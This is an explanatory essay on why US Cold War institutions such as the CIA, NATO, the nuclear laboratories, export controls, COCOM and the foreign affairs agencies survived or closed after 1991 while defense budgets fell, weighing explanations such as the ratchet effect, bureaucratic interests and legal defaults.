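In 1994 Congress and President Clinton set up a commission to review the intelligence agencies. Les Aspin, whom Clinton had dismissed as defense secretary, led it until he died in 1995, and Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, took over. One chapter of its 1996 report, *The Cost of Intelligence*, compares intelligence funding with the rest of the defense budget after inflation. Converted to an index that equals 100 in 1980, its figures look like this:

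| | 1980 | Peak | 1996 | Change from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 100 | 225 (1989) | 180 | −20% |
| Other defense | 100 | 140 (1986) | 96 | −31% |

In 1996, intelligence funding was still 80 percent above its 1980 level, while other defense spending was 4 percent below. Most of that gap came from the 1980s buildup, when intelligence funding grew three times as much as the rest of defense spending. The drawdown added only a small part, since intelligence lost about a fifth of its funding and the rest of defense lost nearly a third.

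Staff numbers followed a similar path. In 1991 Congress and the Bush administration agreed to reduce intelligence personnel by 17.5 percent by 1997. The agencies made most of this cut, which was less than 3 percent a year, by not replacing people who left. They later extended the cuts to 2001, for an expected total of about 24 percent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1997 for the Intelligence Activities* (1996) gives slower targets of 17.5 percent by 1999 and 22.5 percent by 2002.

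In 1996 the main intelligence agencies were still larger than in 1980. The CIA had 8 percent more staff, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had 22 percent more. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had 80 percent more, mainly because it had taken over work and staff from elsewhere. The commission found that every agency had accepted a share of the cuts and that none had needed major restructuring.

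The commission also asked how defense secretaries, who largely determined the intelligence budget, had set their figures. Most had started with the previous year's amount, then considered whether the whole defense budget was rising or falling and looked at new proposals. They had then settled on a slightly generous number, and the effect added up over many years.

The commission could not find a better standard. The two-conflict standard was too narrow, because presidents and diplomats need information that has little to do with fighting a war. It also set no upper limit, since commanders always want to know more about where the enemy is. Foreign threats were an equally poor guide, because an agency that no longer needs to watch one country can usually turn its satellites and agents toward another. Other departments received intelligence free, so they had little reason to ask for less. The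 commission thought further cuts might be possible without harming national security, but it declined to say where.

Some politicians wanted deeper cuts to the intelligence budget. The Los Angeles Times' *Post-Cold War CIA Fighting for Its Future* reported that congressional sources put the secret budget for fiscal 1993 at about $29 billion, after a cut of about $1 billion. Senator Dennis DeConcini had proposed cutting another $500 million, but the Senate Intelligence Committee voted against it. Clinton's campaign plan called for saving $1.5 billion a year for five years. The Cato Institute's *Handbook for Congress* recommended cutting the budget by about a third. By 1996 the Senate committee, which had trimmed every request since 1990, was recommending slightly more for national intelligence than the administration had requested.

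The agencies' targets changed more than their size. The Senate committee directed extra money to work on weapons proliferation, terrorism, drug trafficking and counterintelligence. It also complained of "apparent disarray" in funding for monitoring arms control treaties, because some essential systems had money for only one year. The new treaties depended on this monitoring, so the agencies' survival did not guarantee that they would attend to every task the end of the Cold War had made more important.

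Attempts to reorganize the intelligence agencies mostly failed. In February 1992 the chairmen of the Senate and House intelligence committees, Senator David Boren and Representative Dave McCurdy, proposed putting all the agencies under a new director of national intelligence (Los Angeles Times, *Key Lawmakers Seek Shake-Up of Spy Agencies*). CIA Director Robert Gates responded with a modest internal reorganization. He told the committees that legislation was unnecessary, except for a change giving him more power to move money between agencies (Los Angeles Times, *Gates Unveils Moderate CIA Reorganization*). Later that year Congress passed a milder law that defined the existing director's role for the first time. Congress created a director of national intelligence in 2004, after the September 11 attacks.

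### Senator Moynihan's bills

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, wanted to abolish the CIA. In *Do We Still Need the C.I.A.?* (1991), a New York Times article, he argued that for a quarter of a century the agency had been wrong about the major political and economic questions it was supposed to analyze. He had already introduced a bill to put the secretary of state in charge of intelligence, though he predicted that Congress probably would not undertake a broad reassessment. After the Soviet Union broke up, he also cited the CIA's failure to forecast the collapse.

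He tried again on January 4, 1995, with S. 126, the *Abolition of the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1995*. Its central argument was that a separate CIA had weakened the State Department's leading role in foreign policy. The bill would have given the secretary of state one year to send Congress a plan and two years to take over all of the CIA's functions.

Despite its title, the bill would have ended very little intelligence work. It contained no cuts to funding or staff and no ban on covert operations. It also would not have closed the National Security Agency or the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the spy satellites and had the largest budget of any intelligence agency. The Senate referred the bill to its Intelligence Committee, where it died without a vote.

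Moynihan's campaign to abolish the CIA helped produce the Aspin-Brown Commission, though not in the way he wanted. Johnson (2004), in *The Aspin-Brown Intelligence Inquiry*, recounts that Aspin first planned a White House inquiry into the intelligence failures that preceded the deaths of 18 American soldiers in Somalia. Senator John Warner of Virginia, where the CIA has its headquarters, wanted a separate congressional inquiry that would support the agency. He was worried about Moynihan's calls for abolition and about the damage to morale after investigators discovered that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had spied for Moscow for about a decade. Aspin and Warner compromised on a joint commission of 17 members, including Warner.

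Nine of the commission's 17 staff members had worked for intelligence agencies. Johnson was on the staff, and the CIA's journal published his account, but he is open about how much the commission owed to people who wanted to protect the agency. Such a commission was unlikely to recommend abolishing the CIA. Its budget figures are easier to trust than its recommendations because they helped the CIA's critics at least as much as its defenders.

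### NATO

The treaty that created NATO in 1949 has no end date. Since 1969 any member has been free to leave with a year's notice, but none did so when the Warsaw Pact dissolved. The allies instead adopted a new strategy in November 1991 that focused less on a massive attack from the east and more on instability around Europe's edges.

NATO never fought during the Cold War. In February 1994, its fighters shot down four Bosnian Serb aircraft. In 1995, it bombed Bosnian Serb forces, then led about 60,000 peacekeeping troops into Bosnia. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined on March 12, 1999. Twelve days later, the alliance began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo.

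NATO survived, but the number of American troops in Europe fell from more than 300,000 to about 100,000, and in the late 1990s the alliance decided to reduce its military headquarters from 65 to 20. It kept its original function, the promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. The allies first invoked that promise in September 2001, on behalf of the United States.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

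Three laboratories design American nuclear weapons and keep them working: Los Alamos and Sandia, based in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. In the early 1990s they lost their two most distinctive activities when the country stopped building new types of warhead and stopped setting off nuclear explosions. The last test was in September 1992. Congress imposed a moratorium on testing that autumn, and Clinton extended it the following year.

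In 1993 Congress told the Department of Energy to find ways of keeping the existing weapons reliable without nuclear tests, which led to the stockpile stewardship program. Technicians take a sample of warheads apart each year to look for signs of aging. Scientists simulate nuclear explosions on supercomputers and check the results against data from more than 1,000 past tests. They also conduct experiments on plutonium that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Since the mid-1990s the laboratory directors have reported every year on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable without nuclear tests.

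The program gave all three laboratories a reason to stay open. In February 1995 a government task force under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, recommended that Livermore gradually hand over much of its weapons work. That September Clinton decided that the country needed all three, which also helped him win support for a permanent ban on testing. Clinton signed the ban in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

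The Department of Energy's defense spending grew 12 percent between 1985 and 2000, but this does not show that the country was spending more on weapons, because the total also covered cleanup. In July 1995 the Senate debated a spending bill with $11.4 billion for the department's defense programs, according to the Congressional Record (1995). The bill allotted $3.75 billion to weapons activities and almost $6 billion, more than half the total, to cleaning up contamination and managing waste.

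The weapons factories fared worse than the laboratories. Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of warheads, stopped production in 1989 and never resumed. No other American plant could then make the cores in quantity, so the closure also ended the country's large-scale production of them.

### Draft registration

The government's power to draft men expired in 1973. In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter again required young men to register so that a future draft could start quickly. The Selective Service System, which keeps the list of registrants, cost about $25 million a year in the early 1990s.

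In 1993 the House voted to stop funding the Selective Service System, but the Senate disagreed and the funding continued. The Pentagon concluded after a review that the government could suspend draft registration with little risk. In May 1994 Clinton kept registration anyway, calling it cheap insurance in case planners had underestimated a threat.

Draft registration was easier to keep because it placed little burden on anyone. In the 1980s the government had stopped prosecuting men who refused to register, though they could still lose student aid and federal jobs. Nobody could be drafted unless Congress passed a new law. Registration had always been preparation for a possible draft, so after the Soviet collapse its defenders only had to argue that some other large war might come.

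### Export controls under a permanent emergency

In 1949 Congress passed a law allowing the government to control exports in peacetime, mainly to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc. According to a history by the National Academies, people still thought of the controls as temporary. Congress replaced the law several times, most recently with the Export Administration Act of 1979, which expired in 1994 because Congress could not agree on a successor.

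The controls continued almost without interruption. On June 30, 1994, Clinton declared a national emergency in *Executive Order 12923*. Congress then revived the export law for a few weeks, and when it lapsed again in August, he declared another emergency in *Executive Order 12924*. The orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president regulate foreign commerce in response to an unusual threat from abroad. Clinton identified the threat as foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology now that the export law had expired. In his *Message to the Congress on Continuation of Export Control Regulations* (1994), he explained that the existing regulations would remain in effect.

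Reagan had used the same method during shorter lapses in the 1980s, but this time the emergency became routine. Clinton was still extending it in August 2000 because Congress had not renewed the act, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2000). Congress renewed the act that autumn, but only until the following August, when George W. Bush declared a new emergency.

Export controls did not have a permanent statute again until 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2024) explains that the emergency continued because the new law left in place some sanctions powers from the 1979 act, which the president still needed emergency authority to use. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published the latest extension in August.

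The emergency orders preserved the licensing system, but with smaller penalties than the expired act. In 1994 the Clinton administration removed licensing requirements for many ordinary computers and much telecommunications equipment. Officials could still apply the system to new targets, including, much later, exports of advanced AI chips to China. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists several other laws that restrict exports of weapons, nuclear materials, and civilian technology with military uses.

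### How COCOM lost its veto

American export controls were of limited use if a company in an allied country could sell the same product. From 1949 the allies coordinated their rules through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. Its 17 members agreed on lists of restricted goods and met in Paris to decide on exceptions. Grimmett (2006), in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, explains that these decisions required consensus, so any member could veto another's sale. The United States was the member most likely to do so. COCOM was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the decisions through its own laws.

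In November 1993 the members of COCOM agreed to disband it, and it ceased to exist on March 31, 1994. They had hoped to have a replacement ready by then. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, each government would keep using the old COCOM lists until the replacement was ready. The Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997) dates agreement on the new system's principles to September 1995 and adoption of its founding document to July 1996. The new controls took effect that November, more than two and a half years after COCOM closed.

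Part of the delay in setting up COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was over Russia, which had been one of COCOM's main targets and now wanted to join. The United States refused to admit Russia while it was selling weapons to Iran, and other COCOM members refused to start without Russia. In June 1995 Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran, which allowed the arrangement to go ahead. It began with 28 countries and had 40 by the end of 2005. The United States kept China out, partly because of its weapons sales to Iran and Pakistan.

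The Wassenaar Arrangement had more members than COCOM but much weaker rules. Any COCOM member could block another member's sale of a restricted item, such as an advanced machine tool. Under Wassenaar, each government decides for itself, even if another member has already refused to sell an essentially identical item to the same buyer. A government that approves such a sale must tell the other members within 60 days if the item is on the sensitive list. According to Grimmett, the United States proposed in 1999 to ban sales that another member had refused, but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked the change.

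COCOM is the strongest case of a closure that ended a power. The lists and meetings continued, but governments lost their veto over one another's exports. Keeping the committee open might not have saved that veto. France, Britain and West Germany had often been more interested in selling than in restricting sales, and without the Soviet Union the members no longer agreed on whom the rules should target. Washington wanted to name Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but most of the others preferred a general commitment to security and stability that let each country choose its own targets.

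### Strategic Air Command and civil defense

On June 1, 1992, the Air Force closed Strategic Air Command, which had controlled its long-range bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. US Strategic Command opened the same day at the same Nebraska base, under the old command's last leader, General Lee Butler. It took over the planning for nuclear war, including the use of the Navy's missile submarines. Other Air Force commands took over daily management of the bombers, missiles and refueling aircraft.

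The closing of Strategic Air Command in 1992 mattered less to the bomber crews than President Bush's decision the previous September to end their round-the-clock alert. The closure mostly reorganized a force that was already less ready for immediate war. The Air Force later reversed part of that reorganization. In 2007, airmen mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and two years later the service put its nuclear bombers and missiles back under a single command.

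The Civil Defense Act of 1950 authorized federal planning of shelters, warnings and evacuations for an attack. Congress never spent much on this work, and in 1981 it began allowing local officials to use civil defense money to prepare for natural disasters as well. In October 1994, Congress repealed the act but moved most of its provisions to the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency continued to run the programs.

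Civil defense kept its legal powers under new provisions but largely lost its original purpose. The provisions applied to all hazards, from hurricanes to enemy attack, and in practice officials spent most of their effort on disasters that happened regularly. Strategic Air Command changed in the opposite way, as its work continued after its name disappeared.

### The fight over the foreign affairs agencies

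Three agencies outside the State Department carried out parts of American foreign policy. USIA, created in 1953, ran foreign broadcasts and cultural exchanges to explain the United States to people abroad. ACDA, created in 1961, prepared and negotiated arms control agreements. USAID, created the same year, managed economic aid.

In November 1994, President Clinton's secretary of state, Warren Christopher, made the first post-Cold War proposal to merge the agencies, but they lobbied against it and Vice President Al Gore rejected it. In *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Tierney (1995) urged Congress to revisit the idea of closing ACDA. Tierney, who had worked there for twelve years, argued that existing treaties would take decades to carry out and left too little to negotiate. He still wanted the State, Defense and Energy departments to take over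 most of its functions, and he proposed two new commissions to check treaty compliance and prevent the spread of weapons.

In March 1995 Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, introduced a plan to abolish all three agencies. Five former secretaries of state supported him. He told the Senate that the Congressional Budget Office estimated his bill would save $3.66 billion over four years, mostly by reducing bureaucracy. Christopher and Clinton threatened a veto. On August 1 the Senate voted 55 to 45 to end debate, five votes short of the 60 needed (Voteview, *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 345*, 1995).

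According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress*, Congress softened the plan until it required the president to close only one agency of his choice, which most people expected to be ACDA. Clinton vetoed that version in April 1996, partly because he thought it interfered with his right to manage the executive branch.

A year later Clinton himself proposed much of the consolidation. His administration badly wanted the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Senator Jesse Helms had kept in his committee for months. On April 17, 1997, Senate leaders said they would schedule a debate on the treaty. The next day the White House announced that the State Department would absorb both ACDA and USIA. Officials called the timing a coincidence, but many observers thought Clinton could not get the treaty without making concessions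 on other issues. The Senate approved the treaty the following week.

House Republicans then delayed the merger for 18 months by tying it to restrictions on international family planning money. In October 1998 Congress included the merger in a large spending bill, which Clinton signed.

| | Size shortly before the merger | What the 1998 law did |
|---|---|---|
| ACDA | About 250 staff, $41.5 million a year | Moved it into the State Department by April 1999 |
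| USIA | 6,828 staff, $1.1 billion a year | Moved information and exchange programs into the State Department by October 1999 and made broadcasting independent |
| USAID | About 7,800 staff, including contractors | Kept it separate, but put its head under the secretary of state |

Closing ACDA could not have saved much money, because its budget was less than 1 percent of the State Department's. The administration did not expect significant savings in the early years of the plan and was not discussing layoffs at the department. Officials said they wanted better coordination more than lower spending. Critics doubted that the plan would improve coordination, because they considered the State Department badly managed and already overloaded with decisions.

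Congress took some care to protect the functions it was moving. It made broadcasting independent so that foreign listeners would not treat the news as the State Department's official line. It also kept the rules barring USIA from directing its programs at Americans. Arms control got its own under secretary of state, and the administration promised to retain ACDA's technical and legal experts.

But arms control lost an independent advocate when ACDA's staff moved. ACDA's director had been the government's principal adviser on the subject, with direct access to the president. Under the administration's plan, the new under secretary would communicate with the president through the secretary of state, who had many other interests to balance. The Congressional Research Service thought the practical effects would probably be small, because ACDA's director had been doing both jobs since December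 1997. This was a reasonable forecast for the first few years, but an independent advocate matters most when a president or secretary of state has little interest in arms control.

USAID kept its separate status for another 25 years or so. In 2025 the Trump administration canceled most of the agency's programs and moved the rest to the State Department, where Helms had wanted to put them thirty years earlier.

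## Why did institutions last while budgets fell?

Budgets fell while institutions lasted partly because an institution can shrink without closing. If Congress had cut every Cold War agency by a third, their total spending would have fallen by a third, but all of them would still have been open. NATO survived while the number of American troops in Europe dropped by two thirds.

The table sets out five explanations for why so few institutions closed after their main opponent disappeared. Most can account for the institutions that survived, so the closures are a better test of the explanations.

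| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratchet effect | Spending and powers stay well above their level before the crisis | A full return to that level |
| Bureaucratic and congressional interests | Institutions with strong defenders survive, whether or not the country needs them | Closures that strong defenders opposed |
| Adaptable assets | Institutions survive if their staff and procedures suit new work | The closure of an adaptable institution |
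| Real need | Institutions survive if they still have a job to do | Survival without a job, or closure with one |
| Legal defaults | Institutions survive if they continue until someone acts to end them | Frequent repeals, or survivals that took a deliberate decision |

The CIA and the US Information Agency (USIA) are useful for comparing these explanations. Both dated from the early Cold War, and neither had an expiration date. In early 1995 senators introduced bills to move each into the State Department. Moynihan's bill on the CIA died in committee, but USIA closed in 1999.

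### The ratchet effect

The ratchet effect is the claim that government grows in a crisis and afterward shrinks only part of the way back. Higgs gave the best-known account of it in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. During a crisis the government creates agencies, spends more and takes on new powers. By the time the crisis ends, officials, contractors and members of Congress have careers tied to the new programs, and the public has grown used to them, so they all resist a full return to the earlier size.

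Higgs thought the 1990s fitted this pattern. In an article for the Independent Institute after the September 11 attacks, he granted that the military budget had fallen since 1992 and had not kept up with the economy. But he said that it had fallen only to its usual Cold War level, and that the Pentagon was still buying the kinds of weapons it had developed to fight the Soviet Union.

Real defense budgets and troop numbers both fell by about a third, which should not have happened if the interests left over from a crisis were strong enough to block any large reduction. Higgs's own description of the Cold War, as a steady level of spending with temporary buildups, also weakens the case for a strong ratchet. Spending came back down after the Vietnam and Reagan buildups, so neither left a lasting increase.

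The Korean War did leave a ratchet in military spending. By Higgs's figures, annual military purchases never exceeded $60 billion between 1947 and 1950 and never fell below $143 billion after 1952, both in 1982 prices. If the whole Cold War counts as the crisis, the late 1940s are the right baseline, and whether spending ratcheted up depends on the measure. After inflation, the country spent roughly three times as much in the late 1990s as in the most expensive of those early years. As a share of the economy, however, defense took 3.0 percent in 2000, compared with 4.3 percent in 1947, the low point just after the Second World War. Higgs could fairly object that a country does not need a larger military just because it has become richer, which would favor the inflation-adjusted measure.

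The ratchet effect explains government powers better than it explains spending. Presidents used emergency orders to keep Cold War export controls in force long after the law authorizing them had lapsed. The end of COCOM counts against the ratchet effect, because the allies gave up their veto over one another's exports and never got it back.

It is harder to tell whether USIA's closure counts against the ratchet theory, because most of the agency's programs moved to other offices. Almost any large organization leaves something behind when it closes, so if the theory counts that as partial survival and predicts nothing more, it is hard to disprove. The theory also cannot explain why the CIA survived and USIA closed, because the same crisis produced both agencies.

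### Agencies and their defenders

Government agencies rarely close. In *Spying Blind*, a book on the CIA and FBI before September 11, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) cites a study by Herbert Kaufman, which found that 85 percent of the agencies that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. An agency's employees want to keep it, and so do members of Congress who gain influence by overseeing it. Members who want to change it have little to gain, because few voters care how Washington organizes intelligence.

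Zegart measured how much the intelligence agencies changed after the Cold War. She found twelve unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism, published between 1991 and September 2001 by commissions, government offices and think tanks. Together they made 340 recommendations for the CIA, the FBI and the other intelligence agencies. Officials carried out 35 in full, 30 in part and 7 to an unknown extent. The other 268, or 79 percent, led to no action.

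The totals add up, but two numbers in her text do not match her tables. She writes that a House committee's staff study made 82 recommendations and that a Council on Foreign Relations task force made nearly 40, but the tables give 75 and 29. The reason may be that she excluded some recommendations. According to her appendix, the twelve studies originally contained 559 recommendations on all subjects. She dropped 20 that proposed no concrete step or dealt only with saving money, and another 25 whose outcomes she could not establish. Of the remaining 514, 340 concerned intelligence.

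Zegart checked government documents and asked at least two people who knew the study or the agency to decide whether officials had carried out a recommendation. When they disagreed, she recorded the more favorable answer, which probably overstates progress. Other choices may understate progress. The FBI's strategic plan, which supplied 54 of the recommendations, ran until 2003. Another 42 came from four studies that appeared at least partly in 2000 or 2001, so agencies had little time to act on many of them.

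The next table applies the most generous possible correction for each problem. It counts all 25 missing recommendations as intelligence recommendations that officials carried out. It also treats all 96 recommendations with late deadlines or publication dates as failures and removes them.

| | Recommendations | Carried out in full | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zegart's count | 340 | 10% | 79% |
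| With the 25 missing ones | 365 | 16% | 73% |
| Without the 96 late ones | 244 | 14% | 70% |
| With both corrections | 269 | 22% | 64% |

Her main finding holds even under these assumptions, but it has other weaknesses that recalculation can't fix. She counts every recommendation equally, and 94 asked for better coordination among agencies, so a single blocked reform could appear as several failures. The 35 successes may also be less impressive than they look. The book says that several only urged officials to keep studying a problem, whereas a blog post about the book, Zegart's *9/11* (2007), says most did. She also gives no comparable figure for commissions on other subjects. Governments ignore many reports, so a 10 percent success rate may be ordinary.

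A larger problem is that Zegart measured resistance to reform, not survival. Many of the studies proposed strengthening the intelligence agencies, for example by recruiting more spies or giving the director of central intelligence more control. The director controlled less than a fifth of the intelligence budget, and the Pentagon nearly all the rest. According to CSIS, the idea of a single powerful director first surfaced in 1955, and bureaucratic and political resistance defeated later versions in 1976, 1985 and 2002. Agencies defended their independence whether a reform would have made the intelligence system stronger or weaker.

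The difficulty of passing laws may explain some of this inaction, but not every reform needed a law. In the late 1990s CIA Director George Tenet declared that intelligence officials had to work in another agency before joining the senior ranks. Zegart reports that every agency ignored him, including the CIA. That failure did not involve Congress, so it is good evidence that the agencies themselves resisted change.

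The closures show the limits of this explanation. USIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) both had defenders, who defeated the first merger proposal but lost two years later, when Helms was holding up a treaty Clinton wanted. Moynihan, whose bill would have had the State Department take over the CIA, had no comparable leverage. The Senate also sent his bill to the Intelligence Committee, which might have lost some of its influence if the bill had passed. Interests can therefore explain why the CIA survived and USIA did not, but only if they include the interests of people who wanted an agency closed.

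### Assets that could serve new purposes

Bureaucratic interests explain NATO's survival less well. McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, accepts that organizations try to survive but points out that NATO lasts only as long as its member governments want it to. He also rejects the view of many realists, who explain alliances mainly by the threats states face, that NATO would break up when the Soviet threat disappeared. He argues that theories about how international institutions help governments cooperate are better at explaining why the allies kept NATO.

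Keeping an institution usually costs less than building another. Wallander (2000) argues in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* that this answer is incomplete because it does not explain why only some institutions adapt. She divides an institution's rules and procedures into specific assets, which suit one kind of problem, and general assets, which suit many. A plan to stop Soviet tanks in Germany is useful only against that attack, while a headquarters where officers from many countries know how to work together can also run a peacekeeping mission.

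Wallander also argues that countries cooperate on security both to meet outside threats and to manage instability and mistrust, including mistrust among themselves. She predicts that an alliance equipped only for outside threats will disappear when those threats do, but that one that also has general assets, and specific ones for dealing with instability and mistrust, can adapt. NATO (2022), summarizing her work in its own magazine, says the useful assets included its staffs and command structures, its members' integrated militaries and their habit of consulting one another. In the same article, it concedes that taking on a new task does not guarantee success, and gives Afghanistan as the example.

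Wallander tested her hypotheses only on NATO, which had already survived when she wrote, and it is easy to call an asset general after someone has found a new use for it. COCOM offers a more independent check and mostly supports her. The allies' lists of sensitive technology were useful whoever the buyer was, and they passed to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The veto over exports disappeared because it depended on agreement about a common enemy. The Warsaw Pact also ended when the Cold War did, but this is weaker support because most of its members had never freely chosen to join.

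Wallander's distinction predicts which activities will continue better than it predicts which organizations will survive. USIA was closed even though its broadcasting equipment, language skills and exchange programs could serve almost any foreign policy, just as the CIA's analysts and agents could turn to new countries. USIA's adaptability may even have made it easier to close, since the State Department could take over its programs without much redesign.

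### Threats that remained

The simplest explanation is that the country still needed these institutions. Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, and nobody could be sure who would govern it in ten years. Iraq and North Korea were trying to acquire nuclear weapons, and war broke out in Yugoslavia. At his confirmation hearing in February 1993, James Woolsey, Clinton's first CIA director, told senators that the new threats were in many ways harder to observe and understand than the Soviet one.

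Real need is a good explanation for why the nuclear laboratories lasted, because somebody had to make sure the weapons worked as long as the United States kept them. It also broadly explains why the intelligence agencies lasted, but not how they spent their money. Every year from 1994, the CIA director publicly ranked terrorism among the main threats to the country. Yet only 25 trainees became clandestine officers in 1995, and by the late 1990s the CIA had cut its overseas clandestine staff by nearly a third. On September 11, 2001, its Counterterrorist Center had five analysts assigned to Osama bin Laden.

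Zegart takes such figures as evidence that the agencies failed to adapt. Most of the intelligence money went to satellites, which still had uses such as monitoring Russian missiles and supporting troops in the Balkans. But if officials had distributed money according to the threats they described, they would probably have assigned more than five analysts to bin Laden. The agencies may have survived because they were still needed, even though they were slow to change their priorities.

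Anyone who wants to keep an institution can name some danger that justifies it. A fairer test of whether it is needed is the judgment of people who have little stake in the outcome, or who have a reason to favor the institution. Draft registration fails this test. The Pentagon, the main user of any draft, saw little risk in suspending registration, but Clinton kept it.

Need also cannot explain why ACDA and USIA closed, though it may explain why their work continued. ACDA shut while the United States was still carrying out several major arms control treaties and had just joined another. The government kept most of USIA's programs, which suggests that officials thought the country still needed them. Need explains why the CIA survived and USIA did not only if we assume that persuading foreigners had become less important than spying on them. Even then, we would expect a smaller USIA rather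 than a merger that nobody expected to save much money at first.

### What happens if nobody acts

The last explanation is procedural. Congress has to vote on the defense budget every year, so supporters of a high budget have to keep winning that vote. Most agencies and powers continue until someone repeals them, so their supporters only have to prevent repeal.

Budgets were easier to cut than institutions, partly because of inflation. Congress approved almost the same number of dollars for defense in 2000 as in 1985, but rising prices reduced the budget's real value by a third. Closing an agency, however, requires a bill that names it, a majority in both houses, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

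If legal defaults determined which institutions lasted, those that only Congress could end should have lasted better than the rest. The table groups nine cases by who could end them.

| Who could end it | Ended | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, by passing a law | Civil Defense Act, ACDA, USIA | CIA |
| The executive branch alone | Strategic Air Command | Draft registration |
| Member governments | COCOM | NATO |
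| Nobody had to act, because the law expired | | Export controls |

Of the four institutions that only an act of Congress could end, three ended anyway. Draft registration continued, even though Clinton could have suspended it by proclamation, as Gerald Ford did in 1975. These cases therefore do not show that a permanent law protects an institution better than other arrangements.

These cases suggest that legal protection delays change. The Air Force replaced Strategic Air Command within nine months of the decision to take its bombers off alert. Merging the foreign affairs agencies took almost four years from the first proposal to the final law, even though the Senate's leading critic of the agencies and eventually the president both supported closing some of them. The CIA and USIA had the same legal protection, so it cannot explain why only USIA closed, but it does help explain why closing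 USIA took an unusual bargain over a treaty.

Export controls are the most informative case. Most laws stay in force unless Congress repeals them, but the Export Administration Act of 1979 had a sunset clause, which meant it would expire on a set date unless Congress renewed it. Emergency orders kept the licensing system in place after the act expired in 1994. A sunset clause can end a power only if officials cannot get the same power from another law.

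Congress can also close an agency by refusing to fund it in the annual budget. The House tried this with the Selective Service System in 1993, but the Senate restored the money. Each year's budget usually starts from the previous one, as intelligence spending did, so Congress could easily shrink every agency a little but needed a special effort to eliminate one.

### What so few cases can show

One case is enough to show that something can happen. Congress closed USIA even though the agency was adaptable, had defenders and rested on a permanent law, so these traits do not guarantee survival. Export controls show that a power can outlast the law that created it.

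Eleven institutions are too few to measure how much each cause mattered. The main problem is that the explanations for survival overlap. The CIA had powerful friends, staff who could change targets, plausible new threats and a permanent law. Any one of these might have been enough to save it, or it might have needed all four. Zegart had a similar problem. She had first planned to compare how well different foreign policy agencies adjusted to the end of the Cold War, but the officials and experts she asked said none had done particularly well. Without a success to compare with the failures, it is hard to tell which obstacle mattered most.

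The cases are not independent either. One law closed both ACDA and USIA after a dispute involving the same senator and treaty, so the two closures amount to one political event. The eleven are also well-known institutions, not a random sample. Congress may have closed many small Cold War offices that few people remember, and including them would lower the survival rate. The September 11 attacks then ended the test early. Intelligence agencies were still cutting staff in 2001, and nobody knows how far those cuts would have gone.

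A better test would compare every federal agency with a Cold War mission to agencies with other missions over the same years. If both groups closed at about the same rate, the survival of the Cold War agencies would need no special explanation.

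## Did the cuts go too far, and how were they reversed?

American defense budgets stopped falling before the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the autumn of 1998 the heads of the armed services told Congress that their forces were becoming less ready to fight. A few months later President Clinton proposed adding $112 billion to defense plans over six years. Analysts disagreed about how much harm the drawdown had done, and the debate resumed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when the United States and its allies found that they could not make ammunition fast enough.

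### The readiness dispute of 1998

Readiness is the ability of existing units to deploy on short notice and do their jobs. It depends on trained people, working equipment and recent practice. A ready force can still be too small or rely on weapons that will soon wear out.

On September 29, 1998, the service chiefs asked the Senate Armed Services Committee for up to $6.3 billion more for the fiscal year starting two days later, and up to $20.3 billion more for the next. The Los Angeles Times' *GOP, Joint Chiefs Clash Over Spending* (1998) reports that Republican senators, who had warned about readiness for years, accused the chiefs of keeping quiet to support Clinton's budget limits. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, denied intentionally misleading Congress, according to Government Executive's *DoD chiefs taken to task on readiness complaints* (1998).

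The government was running a surplus of more than $60 billion, and the Pentagon was competing for it with Social Security and tax cuts. The chiefs therefore had a reason to stress their problems, but the complaints predated the surplus. Senator John McCain had collected similar warnings from the chiefs in 1993, and the House National Security Committee (1997) found that even in the Army's contingency corps, the most ready in the force, two of the six units had reported lower readiness.

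Brookings' *Shoring Up Military Readiness* gives evidence on both sides:

| | Earlier | Around 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force aircraft fit to fly missions | 85% (early 1990s) | just under 75% |
| Navy ships in home waters ready for most or all missions | 70% (a decade earlier) | 50% |
| Recruits who left within three years | 28% (1980s) | about 35% |
| Recruits with a high school diploma | almost 97% (early to mid-1990s) | 94% |
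| Recruits above the national average on the aptitude test | 73% (early to mid-1990s) | 68% |

Most of these measures had worsened, but recruits were still slightly better qualified than in the 1980s, and the rate of accidental deaths had fallen by about a quarter in ten years. Brookings judged that the forces were, unit for unit, as good as Reagan's, and recommended spending about $10 billion more a year, all of it on readiness.

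The forces of 1998 were in far better condition than the Army of around 1980, though some critics of the budget warned of a "hollow force". The phrase dates from 1980, when General Edward Meyer, the Army's chief of staff, told Congress that he had a hollow Army, with companies and platoons without soldiers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Historical Perspective on "Hollow Forces"* (2012), six of the Army's ten US-based divisions were not ready for combat in 1979, and only half of its recruits in 1980 had finished high school.

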